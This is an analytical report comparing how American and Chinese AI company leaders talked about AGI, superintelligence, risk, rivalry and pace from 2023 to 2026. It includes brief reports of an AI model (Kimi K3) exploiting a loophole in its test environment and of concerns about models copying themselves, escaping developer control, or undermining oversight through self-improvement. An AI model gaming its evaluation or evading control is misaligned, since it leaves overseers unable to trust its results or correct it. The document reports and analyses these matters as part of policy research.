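# Are Chinese and American AI leaders converging in how they talk about AGI? The record from 2023 to 2026

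## Who is being compared, and on what

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at about human level. Since 2023, the heads of the leading AI companies in the United States and China have discussed it in essays, interviews, conference speeches and submissions to governments. In the common account, American leaders moved from warning of human extinction to promising abundance and talking of rivalry with China, while Chinese firms, which had stressed practical applications, began to name AGI and superintelligence as goals after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Both parts of this account became more complicated in 2026, when American leaders returned to warnings and called for a slower pace, and Chinese firms began to speak of AI that improves itself. Whether the two groups are converging depends a good deal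 on which speakers are compared and what counts as agreement.

### The speakers

Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, and Daniela Amodei is its president. Former OpenAI researchers founded the company, which makes the Claude models. Demis Hassabis leads the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, and Mark Zuckerberg leads Meta, the owner of Facebook. Mustafa Suleyman heads the AI division of Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. Elon Musk started xAI after helping to found OpenAI, which he has since sued.

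Four of the eight Chinese companies are large internet groups with older businesses. Eddie Wu is chief executive of Alibaba, an online retail and cloud computing company, and Robin Li runs Baidu, a search company. Tencent owns the messaging service WeChat, and ByteDance created TikTok and builds the Seed models. The other four companies exist mainly to develop AI. Liang Wenfeng runs DeepSeek, which grew out of his hedge fund, High-Flyer. Tang Jie founded Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, and Zhang Peng is its chief executive. Yang Zhilin runs Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and Yan Junjie runs MiniMax.

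The best-known American statements come from chief executives, but the Chinese speakers vary more in rank. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) lists the speakers at AGI-Next, a summit that Tsinghua University and Zhipu held in Beijing in January 2026. They included the founders Tang of Zhipu and Yang of Moonshot, but Alibaba's speaker was Lin Junyang, the technical lead for its Qwen models, and Tencent's was Yao Shunyu, a researcher formerly at OpenAI. A forecast from Lin commits Alibaba to much less than one from Wu, its chief executive. Even a founder may be speaking only for himself. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, a newsletter article on Chinese views of the subject, says that Chinese companies' public remarks on AGI are often personal opinions, because the companies have no single internal definition of the term.

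Officials are another separate group. A speech by Xi Jinping is good evidence of the limits on what Chinese companies can say, but much weaker evidence of what Liang or Wu thinks.

### The terms

The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) gives the most common definition of AGI as the theoretical point at which AI systems match or outperform humans on most cognitive tasks. Companies vary the wording. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares three versions: OpenAI's charter refers to systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", Google DeepMind requires AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, and Suleyman describes the usual standard as human performance at all tasks. None of the three specifies whether the human is the best in the field, an average person or someone picked at random. The Chinese term,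 通用人工智能, is also ambiguous, since it can also mean "general-purpose AI".

Superintelligence (ASI) lies beyond that. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". One proposed route to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better successors with little human involvement, and each successor is better at building the next.

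### Four questions

Four questions make statements comparable. What goal does the speaker name? What danger? What rival? And what pace does the speaker urge?

Goals range from useful products in every industry, through AGI, to superintelligence. Those who hold the first, "application-first" position regard talk of AGI as premature or a distraction. The Georgetown University research center CSET (2025) noted that Alibaba publicly embraced both AGI and superintelligence in 2025. Dangers include misuse by criminals and loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The gravest danger is extinction, which hundreds of signatories ranked with pandemics and nuclear war in a one-sentence statement in 2023. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reproduces the statement.

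The rival in the race to AGI may be a country or another company. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reports that Altman and Amodei have both said a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes the argument that the race is mostly among American firms. Positions on pace range from acceleration to a halt. Pacing falls between the two and means deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than is possible, without stopping.

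Two invented statements show why a single overall verdict would mislead. An American executive says, "We will reach AGI by 2030, and we may lose control of it, so every laboratory should slow down." A Chinese executive says, "We will reach AGI by 2030. The danger is that our foreign competitors get there first, so we are speeding up." Both aim for AGI by 2030, but they disagree about the danger and about whether to slow down or speed up, and only the second mentions a rival. The statements would look similar in a word count but far apart to a diplomat hoping for a joint safety rule. The analysis would be the same if the nationalities were swapped.

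The shared goal may even make matters worse, because two companies with the same goal but different fears have more reason to compete than two companies with different goals.

Showing convergence also requires comparing statements from at least two dates. Speakers who sounded alike in 2023 and still sound alike in 2026 have not converged. Two sides can converge even if only one changes how it talks about AGI. An executive who doesn't mention danger may see none, or may have reasons to keep quiet about it, and neither case counts as disagreement with someone who warns of extinction.

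### Words, beliefs and conduct

Words are what a leader says in public. Beliefs are what the leader thinks, which outsiders can only infer. Conduct is what the company does, including what it tests before a release, how much it spends, and whether it ever delays a model. Convergence in one of these is weak evidence of convergence in the others.

The Biden administration offers an example of the gap between public words and private priorities. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites an Axios report that senior officials talked about ethics, misinformation and job losses, but said in private that they weighed every move by whether it kept China from winning. These were officials, not executives, but there is no obvious reason to expect executives to be more candid.

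What laboratories do can lag behind what they say. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), some laboratories define dangerous capabilities and test for them under their own safety frameworks, while Chinese laboratories had acknowledged this practice but not systematically adopted it. But the paper also notes that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, has moved closer to American and British methods of risk evaluation, although the countries' regulations differ.

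Funding is another test of a stated goal. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article critical of the race narrative, compares Zhipu, which raised about $2 billion across its funding rounds and stock-market listing, with OpenAI, which received $13 billion from Microsoft alone. Two companies can therefore announce the same goal and make very unequal attempts at it. Zhipu's smaller budget does not prove that its ambition is insincere, since Chinese firms have less capital and fewer advanced chips.

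### The limits of the evidence

Most comparisons of the two countries rest on selected quotations, which can be chosen to support almost any conclusion. In early 2025 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, published an imaginary debate between a believer and a skeptic over whether China was racing toward AGI. The believer quoted Liang ("Our destination is AGI") and Yang, who had called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. The skeptic quoted Robin Li, who had said that the most powerful AI of the day was far from AGI. ChinaTalk judged the skeptic's case stronger overall, mainly because of government policy, and added that company founders and policymakers wanted different things.

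Lists compiled for advocacy are more biased. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, gathers statements by Chinese officials and prominent figures to show that they want to coordinate. Such a list shows that these statements exist, but not how many others suggest the opposite.

There appears to be no systematic content analysis of what company leaders in both countries have said about AGI since 2023. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes the field of large-scale research on AI discourse as still relatively small. The nearest match is *Strategising imaginaries* (Mao, Richter and Katzenbach, 2025), which analyzed documents from 2017 to 2023 by companies based in China, Germany and the United States. It found that companies used labels such as "Responsible AI" and "AI for Good" as a hedge,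 to bridge political differences and to handle pressure from regulators. The study covers governance, and its period ends in 2023, when executives' debate about AGI took off. Still, the finding suggests that firms in different countries may adopt the same vocabulary because it is useful to them.

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) has a design closer to the four questions. It coded 44 documents from the two countries and graded convergence as strong, moderate or weak for each type of risk and each approach to governance. It then analyzed only the areas of high and moderate overlap, which suits a search for diplomatic topics but does not show how much the two countries disagree. The documents also concern risk and governance, so they cannot substitute for executives' speeches about AGI.

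On the American side, Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, closely read two essays from autumn 2024, one by Altman of about 1,000 words and one by Amodei of about 10,000. He found four rhetorical moves in both. Each writer denies being a prophet while making prophecies, presents AGI as the next step in history, admits risks within an optimistic story, and makes his own firm seem indispensable without advertising it. Two essays are a very small sample, and Barkett notes that his method cannot show how audiences received them.

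*Slogans or Stance?* (2026) tested several software methods on 80 speeches from Chinese state-owned enterprises, looking for differences in how individual leaders talked about entrepreneurship. Word lists, a topic model (which groups words that tend to occur together) and numerical representations of whole texts all gave weak results. The topic model picked up the speakers' industries rather than their attitudes, and the numerical representations were nearly alike because every speech shared the same corporate and political vocabulary. A language model did better, though about half of its effect could have come from the leaders' personal style. Founders of private AI companies probably speak less formulaically than the heads of state firms, but a rising count of the word "AGI" in Chinese speeches would still show only that the word had spread.

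Translation also adds uncertainty. The *Forum* of DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, points out that 可控 ("controllable") can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. It says that 失控 ("loss of control"), which Xi used about AI in July 2026, probably means systems that escape human control, but that it is unclear how far China's leaders share Western worries about such systems.

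Some of the most interesting remarks are second-hand. The transcript of AGI-Next came from a Chinese influencer's account. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, relay what unnamed people told them around the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Transformer repeats a *New Yorker* report that Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", a claim that one official later dismissed as a sales pitch. Nobody outside the room can check the private remarks, though people who attended AGI-Next can dispute its transcript.

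Speakers in both countries also have reasons to adjust what they say. Chinese companies depend on the state's goodwill. Baidu demonstrated its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023 but, according to ChinaTalk, waited months for a license to offer it to the public. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, according to Graylin and colleagues. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that prominent Chinese figures sometimes repeat a message because they were instructed to, but have considerable freedom on questions that top-level policy has not settled. That argument concerns scientists and other intellectuals, and may apply less to executives whose companies could lose a license.

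American executives face different pressures, both legal and political. Fletcher and Khan describe leaked documents under which OpenAI could not declare AGI until its technology had generated $100 billion in profits, and Musk claims in his lawsuit that GPT-4 was already a form of AGI, so Altman's use of the word could have legal consequences. Politics also matters. OpenAI's submission on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count, and invokes it in every proposal.

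Investors in both countries listen to what AI leaders say about AGI. Zhu Song-Chun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, says that most people in companies who talk about AGI use it as a fundraising term, but he promotes a competing approach and is not a neutral judge. Barkett accepts that the American essays help sustain company valuations, but he thinks this explanation is incomplete because the essays also help give their writers the authority to speak about humanity's future.

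### Timeline

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | China's Politburo calls for the development of 通用人工智能 | ChinaTalk |
| May 2023 | Hundreds of signatories endorse a one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI | *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* |
| September 23, 2024 | Altman publishes *The Intelligence Age* | Barkett |
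| October 2024 | Amodei publishes *Machines of Loving Grace* | Barkett |
| January 20, 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1; President Trump revokes Biden's executive order on AI | Transformer |
| Early 2025 | Alibaba commits over 380 billion yuan to cloud and AI infrastructure, and Wu names AGI as its ultimate goal | ChinaTalk |
| July 2025 | The White House releases its AI Action Plan | Transformer |
| October 4, 2025 | NBC News reports on Alibaba's embrace of AGI and superintelligence | CSET |
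| January 10, 2026 | Tsinghua University and Zhipu hold AGI-Next in Beijing | ChinaTalk |
| March 2026 | China's 15th Five-Year Plan includes a line on exploring paths to general AI | Transformer |
| July 2026 | Xi speaks of "loss of control" at the World AI Conference | DigiChina |

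## Four readings of the record

Close observers explain these statements in four ways. Some think Chinese companies have adopted Silicon Valley's goal and much of its language. Others see a lasting difference, with China wanting AI for its economy and only American companies racing to AGI. A third explanation is that developers start warning about AI when their own systems frighten them, so companies that are behind will do so later. A fourth is that leaders in both countries mostly say what regulators, investors and governments want to hear. These explanations can overlap. For example, someone may believe that Altman's words follow the politics of the day and that Liang is sincere about AGI.

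### Convergence

The case for convergence begins with how differently Chinese executives used to talk about AGI. In a September 2025 column for ChinaTalk, Afra Wang, a writer on Chinese technology, described an AGI "faith gap" in which people in the Chinese industry used the term constantly but did not believe in AGI. Heads of large companies preferred phrases like "inclusive AI" and rarely discussed machines that surpass humans. Wang saw no Chinese counterpart to Hassabis, who builds AI and publicly describes the future it may bring, or to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer known for warning that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence.

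Part of her explanation is political. In 2020 Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, challenged China's regulators in a speech shortly before the payments company Ant was due to list on the stock market, and the listing fell through. A campaign against internet companies followed. The ride-hailing company Didi was fined $1.2 billion, and Wang Xing of the delivery company Meituan drew scrutiny for posting a Tang dynasty poem that some readers took as criticism of the state. Many founders became afraid of saying the wrong thing in public, though they kept studying Silicon Valley closely.

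Afra Wang writes that the mood changed after DeepSeek's success in early 2025 set off a wave of national pride in technology. That September, Wu told Alibaba's annual conference that AGI was all but certain and that superintelligence would follow. Wang believes that no major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence before, and that Wu borrowed heavily from Silicon Valley. Chinese enthusiasts also look to Silicon Valley. ChinaTalk's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* describes an online guide that ranks the world's AI leaders, with Americans, including Altman, at the top. The highest-ranked leader based in China is Robin Li, in ninth place.

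The believer in ChinaTalk's staged debate argues that belief in AGI extends beyond founders. Allen Zhu, a prominent Chinese investor, called AGI advocates delusional in 2024, but by February 2025 he was saying DeepSeek had almost made him believe in AGI. The Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) of support for AI over five years. Gao Wen, a scientist who once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in the party newspaper *People's Daily* that the world was moving from weak AI to strong AI. The believer concedes that China has no computing clusters of 100,000 chips, but blames American export controls. The believer also counts Chinese worries about existential risk as evidence, since people who fear AGI must think it possible.

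An obvious objection is that the Chinese government mostly promotes applications. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research group, answers that Beijing sees no need to choose between AGI and the spread of everyday AI and is combining them. CSET's work on Wuhan similarly presents AI's exposure to real-world problems as a step toward general AI. This answer is reasonable, but Jamestown's evidence that the party-state now considers AGI attainable includes Wu's speech, and a chief executive's speech is a poor guide to what the party thinks.

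Spending is the weakest part of the case. ChinaTalk's skeptic calculates that Alibaba's investment plan comes to about $17.5 billion a year, while Amazon alone spent $77.8 billion in 2024. The Bank of China's trillion yuan also has to cover robotics, new materials and biomanufacturing. The skeptic cites an estimate that China added more than a million chips in 2024, enough for several giant clusters, but spread them across small and often underused ones. The skeptic thinks an investor who expected AGI soon would have concentrated them.

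Wang claims less than a full convergence of beliefs. She had just spent five weeks in China, where AI seemed to be everywhere "but also nowhere seriously," and founders were still waiting for Silicon Valley's next breakthrough so they could chase it. She found Wu's speech new because a large Chinese company was offering a grand vision of the future at all.

If the convergence reading is right, talk of AGI should spread from start-ups to the older internet groups, and spending should follow. Chinese leaders should also pick up some of Silicon Valley's fears, because the fears and the hopes come from the same body of ideas. In early 2025, ChinaTalk proposed a stricter test, which was whether the government or major investors would radically centralize resources while changing their tone in public. A later essay in The Wire China argues against the idea that China is "not AGI-pilled" (not convinced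 that AGI is near and will change everything), citing two Chinese models of 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.2. The models are good evidence that Chinese companies care about frontier AI, but weaker evidence that they are convinced AGI is near, since a company that only wanted to sell better software would also want a better model.

### Lasting difference

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, and the researcher Kristy Loke made the opposite case in The Wire China in September 2025. They argue that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt AGI is imminent and consider current methods promising but probably inadequate. The country's top leaders have not made AGI a national target, and it is unclear whether they want it. They want growth from the wide use of AI, so that the economy can depend less on cheap exports. When Chinese models caught up with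 Western ones in 2024, the government responded by promoting adoption harder, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a national AGI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. They conclude that the race to AGI is between American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation.

In *Does China care about AGI?*, Kyle Chan (2026), who studies Chinese industrial policy at the Brookings Institution, makes the narrower claim that Beijing doesn't share Chinese company leaders' enthusiasm for AGI. He accepts that the leaders themselves are pursuing it. Zhang, for example, said Zhipu was founded to explore what AGI ultimately is, and Yang named Moonshot after his mission to reach it. Chan asks why Beijing is less enthusiastic, when Chinese and American policymakers largely agree about what is at stake in quantum technology, nuclear fusion and space.

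Chan offers three reasons. First, people in China are less sure that adding computing power to today's language models will produce AGI, and Chinese executives don't give the very short timelines that some Americans do. Second, few people in China assume that whoever reaches AGI first wins everything. Yao Shunyu of Tencent told the AGI-Next summit that Chinese teams can quickly copy a technical approach once someone has proved it, as they did with electric vehicles. Third, Chinese policymakers treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. Chan observes that nobody "won" the internet, and says Beijing is concerned with who can make the most of AI over the long run.

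Chan also considers whether Beijing might be racing in secret. He thinks a government in a hurry would have let in as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as possible, taken over private data centers to pool their computing power, and stopped Chinese companies from giving away their best models. In February 2026 it was doing none of these. This is the most useful part of his argument because outsiders can watch for these signs. The third may already be changing. Graylin and colleagues found in July that the leaders of Chinese laboratories reported no official pressure to keep their models closed, but also noted public reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on advanced domestic models.

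His evidence from official language is less convincing. Chan cites a 2023 *People's Daily* article to argue that the Politburo used 通用人工智能 to mean a general-purpose tool. But the passage he translates equates "general AI" with "strong AI" and describes a system that generalizes as humans do and solves unfamiliar problems creatively. That is fairly close to the American idea of AGI, although the article contains no deadline or prediction of upheaval.

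Official plans don't use the word AGI, but that may not mean much either. The government's AI+ plan of August 2025, which sets targets for spreading AI through the economy, does not mention AGI. Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's “AI+” Policy* quotes Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, as saying that the plan does not mention chips either, and that neither omission means the government fails to see their importance.

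Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy, thinks this reading was safer in 2017 than it is now. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, she points out that the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 lists 通用人工智能 separately from "general-purpose large models," which would be odd if the two meant the same thing. She calls Beijing "AGI-curious." In her view, scientists and companies are driving this interest by presenting AGI research in the language of official economic goals. In April 2025 one such scientist, Zheng Nanning, briefed the Politburo at a session chaired by Xi.

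The two versions of this argument have different implications for a comparison of company leaders. If China as a whole isn't racing, the AGI talk of Chinese executives must be either marginal or empty. If it is only Beijing that isn't racing, executives in the two countries may have converged while their governments have not. *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026), which he gave to a House committee in April, makes the narrower argument, describing only the goal of "Chinese policymakers."

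If either version is right, Chinese leaders can be expected to keep discussing AGI without short deadlines and in connection with factories, hospitals and other practical uses, and Beijing can be expected to leave computing power with private companies. If an American laboratory announced that it had reached AGI, Chinese leaders would probably respond as latecomers to a useful technology and plan to copy it, perhaps more cheaply.

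### Different stages

In September 2026, after a week of American warnings that AI could end humanity, the *Wall Street Journal* asked why Chinese developers seemed calmer. In the report, which Mint (2026) republished, Qian suggests that people at American laboratories "may see more dangerous things" because their systems are more advanced. Some engineers at Chinese laboratories similarly told the newspaper that they believed they were months or more behind and that an existential threat seemed remote to them.

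According to this argument, developers become frightened mainly by what they see their own systems do. Because American systems reach each new level of ability first, American developers become frightened first, and Chinese developers should follow once their systems reach the same level. Nationality and ideology play little part, so if the two countries' positions were reversed, Chinese developers would be giving the warnings.

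Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of Huawei, has drawn an odd conclusion from the same premise. According to Mint's *AI race*, an opinion column, he wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the dangers that Americans were debating, and said Chinese developers might need to speed up so that they could "also feel the risks." Testing for the risks this way could bring them about, though Xu added that developers would need to find a balance.

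Some evidence from 2026 fits this reading. Chinese leaders do seem to be talking more about danger as their systems improve. A recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by Liang, warns that the behavior of AI agents can be "untrustworthy," and Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. In July, Tang told Zhipu's employees that the company would spend two years on AI that can improve itself, and he promised billions of dollars for understanding how AI makes decisions. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li 2026) reports that by November Tang was calling self-improvement a critical path to AGI that also created new risks for human oversight.

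The timing is harder to explain. If fear follows capability, American warnings should have grown steadily louder from 2023 onward, but in the common account they faded in 2024 and 2025, while the systems were improving quickly. The Chinese record has a similar problem. The Wire China's essay describes Zhipu's GLM-4 and DeepSeek's V3, both released in 2024, as matching the Western frontier. If the American systems of early 2023 were enough to frighten their makers, Chinese developers had systems at least as frightening by the end of 2024.

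A defender could reply that the warnings of 2023 concerned future systems more than existing ones. That is probably true, but it would mean the fear came from expectations, which can differ between developers with equally good models. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post, jacquesthibs (2026) reports one observer's impression that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence, and suspects that this shapes how they think about risk. Qian also pointed to something besides capability, telling the *Journal* that Chinese researchers don't have the same culture of evaluating AI's effects on society.

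A Chinese company could also leave others to worry about safety. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, interviewed in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson 2026), thinks Chinese laboratories see themselves as "fast followers" that can use American work on safety. If so, they might stay quiet about the danger even after their systems became dangerous, because they expected an American solution to be available.

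The reading predicts that Chinese warnings will come first from the most advanced laboratories, some months after the American ones, and will often follow particular incidents. It doesn't predict that anyone will slow down. The *Journal* reports that when Anthropic released Mythos, a system that finds security flaws automatically, Beijing reacted with alarm and pushed Chinese companies to match it. Zhipu said in August that it had matched Mythos.

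### Strategic speech

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, testified beside Altman at the Senate's first AI hearing in May 2023. Altman called for government regulation at that hearing, but argued against most of it when he returned to the Senate two years later. In *Two Years Ago Today in AI History* (2025), Marcus says he believed Altman the first time and probably shouldn't have. He considers Altman exceptionally good at sensing what people want to hear and saying it.

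People change their minds, so a change of position over two years is weak evidence of insincerity. Marcus's stronger evidence comes from 2023 alone. While Altman was telling Congress that he supported regulation, OpenAI was lobbying the European Union to weaken its AI Act, and at one point Altman threatened to withdraw from the EU. A change of mind cannot explain giving two governments different messages at the same time. A person might favor one kind of regulation and oppose another, but Marcus thinks the record as a whole suggests that Altman adjusts his words to his listeners.

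Transformer makes a similar argument about the race with China. Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restrictions on facial recognition would put Americans behind their Chinese competitors, two years after he jogged around Tiananmen Square while courting the Chinese government. Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models, warned that the bill would let China take the lead.

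Companies have even drawn opposite policy conclusions from the same rivalry. Anthropic says the United States must stay ahead of China and should therefore sell it fewer advanced chips. Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Nvidia's business very likely influences its view of the national interest.

Incentives in China are comparable. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's editor, introduced Wang's column by saying that Wu had seemed sincere to him, but that the rise in Alibaba's share price probably best explained the company's new talk. Investors everywhere were rewarding companies that promised great things from AI. Qian notes that Zhang gave one of his interviews about AGI just before Zhipu's stock-market listing, and that some state-backed laboratories justify AGI research by interpreting the AI+ plan creatively. An executive may therefore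 sincerely stress AGI to investors and practical applications to officials.

On this reading, leaders can easily make claims about AGI that outsiders usually can't check. They depend on audiences that reward particular messages, and audiences in both countries now reward ambition, so leaders in Beijing and San Francisco can use similar wording without holding similar beliefs. If so, a leader's message should change when the audience changes, for instance after an election or before a share offering, even if the technology hasn't changed. Leaders' public statements should also differ from their lobbying.

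But a critic can find a selfish motive for almost any statement. If an executive warns of extinction, the critic can say he is advertising his product's power. If he stops, the critic can say he is reassuring investors. Transformer acknowledges that some people who promote the race narrative believe it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the free world's survival depended on beating China to AGI, and then started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centers. He profits if people believe him, but someone who sincerely held his views might well make the same investments.

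Statements that harm the speaker's own interests are better evidence of belief. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* relays claims by Altman and Amodei in late 2026 that their companies had slowed internal development. Altman said this had put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage. If that is accurate, self-interest alone does not easily explain the slowdown, though the evidence for the disadvantage is largely Altman's own word.

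People may also repeat a convenient story because they are anxious. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead over China would make them comfortable with slowing down, and getting no clear answer. The belief that China was about to win persisted even though measurements kept showing Chinese models months behind. Qian attributes this belief mainly to fear of losing, which leads people to overreact to selective evidence. A company's lobbyists can exploit that fear even if they didn't create it.

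### Where the readings part

The four readings give different answers to five questions of fact.

One question is whether American leaders' warnings really lapsed between 2023 and 2026. If leaders stopped warning while their systems became more capable, that is strong evidence against the different-stages reading. If they kept warning in essays and interviews but talked to officials about China, there was no lapse to explain, and the evidence for the strategic-speech reading is stronger.

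Some Chinese founders also had AGI as a goal before R1 came out. Liang named it as DeepSeek's goal in 2024, and Yang had it in mind when he named his company. For these founders, R1 may have changed the size of their audience more than their aims. The convergence reading requires an actual change, and older companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are the best place to look for one.

Chinese and American leaders may also use the same words for different ideas. Qian finds that many Chinese scientists expect AGI to need robots and long experience of the physical world, while Americans more often imagine software that rapidly rewrites itself. If company leaders are divided in the same way, they could be using "AGI" to refer to different machines with different dangers.

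Each side's response to the other's warnings also helps test these readings. In late 2026, Gong applied the strategic-speech reading to Amodei and Altman when he said that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, not powerful figures with vested interests. A Chinese executive who rejects a warning because his systems aren't yet dangerous may accept it as his models become more capable, but one who thinks the warning is a trick to hold China back probably won't.

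Finally, the readings differ on whether what AI leaders say predicts what their laboratories do. In February 2026 MiniMax, which its Chinese peers widely regard as a purely commercial company, claimed that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code, but did not call this recursive self-improvement. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported a system that had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days, also without using the term. Qian thinks both were attempting what Americans would call recursive self-improvement. She doesn't accuse them of hiding anything, since a company can want AI that writes code without having a theory of AGI. But comparing speeches would have missed both projects and made the two countries' laboratories look further apart than they were.

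## What American leaders said from 2023 to 2025: from extinction warnings to abundance and rivalry

Altman changed his public message more than any other head of an American AI company between 2023 and 2025. Amodei kept his warnings and added rivalry with China to them. The heads of Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia had not joined the earlier extinction warnings. The common account, that American leaders moved from extinction warnings to talk of abundance and rivalry, therefore describes OpenAI fairly well but is a poor description of the rest of the industry.

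### The warnings of May 2023

Altman first testified to Congress on May 16, 2023, before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them", according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023). When Senator John Kennedy asked for two or three specific reforms, Altman proposed three. A new agency would license any AI project above a certain level of capability and could revoke licenses. Models would have to pass safety tests before release, including a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control. Experts independent of both the company and the agency would audit the results.

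Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was meant for the approach to AGI, which might take a long time. He did not want it for the models of the time. He preferred to base the licensing threshold on what a model could do. When Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him for examples, he suggested models that could manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. He said a threshold based on computing power would be easier to apply but would have to change as algorithms became more efficient.

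Extinction came up only indirectly. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out a line Altman wrote in 2015 calling superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Marcus, testifying beside him, pointed out that Altman still hadn't named his worst fear. Altman then answered in milder terms than he had used in 2015, saying that he feared the industry would "cause significant harm to the world" and that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong".

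Altman was blunter six days later in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which he published on OpenAI's website with his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. "Given the possibility of existential risk," they wrote, "we can't just be reactive." They wanted the leading developers to coordinate. For example, governments could set up a project that existing efforts would join, or developers could agree to limit how much frontier AI improved each year, which people now call pacing.

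They wrote that the world would probably eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The new agency would inspect the most powerful AI systems, require audits and restrict the systems' release. Companies could begin by following such rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then impose them. The three founders did not mention China. They did not want to halt the work, and argued that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, which might still fail.

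On May 30, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released the one-sentence extinction statement it had organized. Its signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed, as did Suleyman, who then ran the start-up Inflection AI, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, a former president of Baidu, also signed.

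Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, did not sign the extinction statement, and neither did Zuckerberg, Musk or Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia. In March, however, Musk had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Unlike the letter, the extinction statement did not call for any law, delay or change in anyone's plans, so a chief executive could sign it and keep building at full speed.

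Altman opposed the six-month pause. At the Senate hearing he said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months, but that audits and safety standards mattered more than a fixed pause. He expected developers to eventually find something they didn't understand and need to stop, but he had not seen it yet. So in 2023 he was already arguing for continued development, under conditions that a government would set.

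### Altman's two testimonies

Altman returned to the Senate on May 8, 2025, this time before the Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, had called the hearing "Winning the AI Race". Comparing the two hearings on the four questions about goal, danger, rival and pace shows what had changed. The 2023 quotations below come from Hendrix's transcript. The 2025 quotations come from Altman's written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), and Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025).

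| Question | May 2023 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What goal? | Tools that could help with problems such as climate change and cancer, with AGI at an unknown date | AGI "during President Trump's time in office", followed by an "Intelligence Age" |
| What danger? | "Significant harm to the world", including manipulation, new biological agents and models that copy themselves | "New risk areas", but with good outweighing bad "by orders of magnitude" |
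| What rival? | "China or somebody else", who might gain if rules slowed American industry | An "authoritarian" version of AI, with China behind by "not a huge amount of time" |
| What pace? | No fixed pause, but licenses and safety tests for the most powerful models | "Sensible regulation that does not slow us down" |

Altman reminded the senators that Brockman, testifying at Cruz's first AI hearing in 2016, had put AGI 10 to 100 years away. OpenAI was now confident of reaching it by the end of Trump's term, in January 2029. Altman admitted that AGI was "a weakly defined term" and described it as a system that could tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields.

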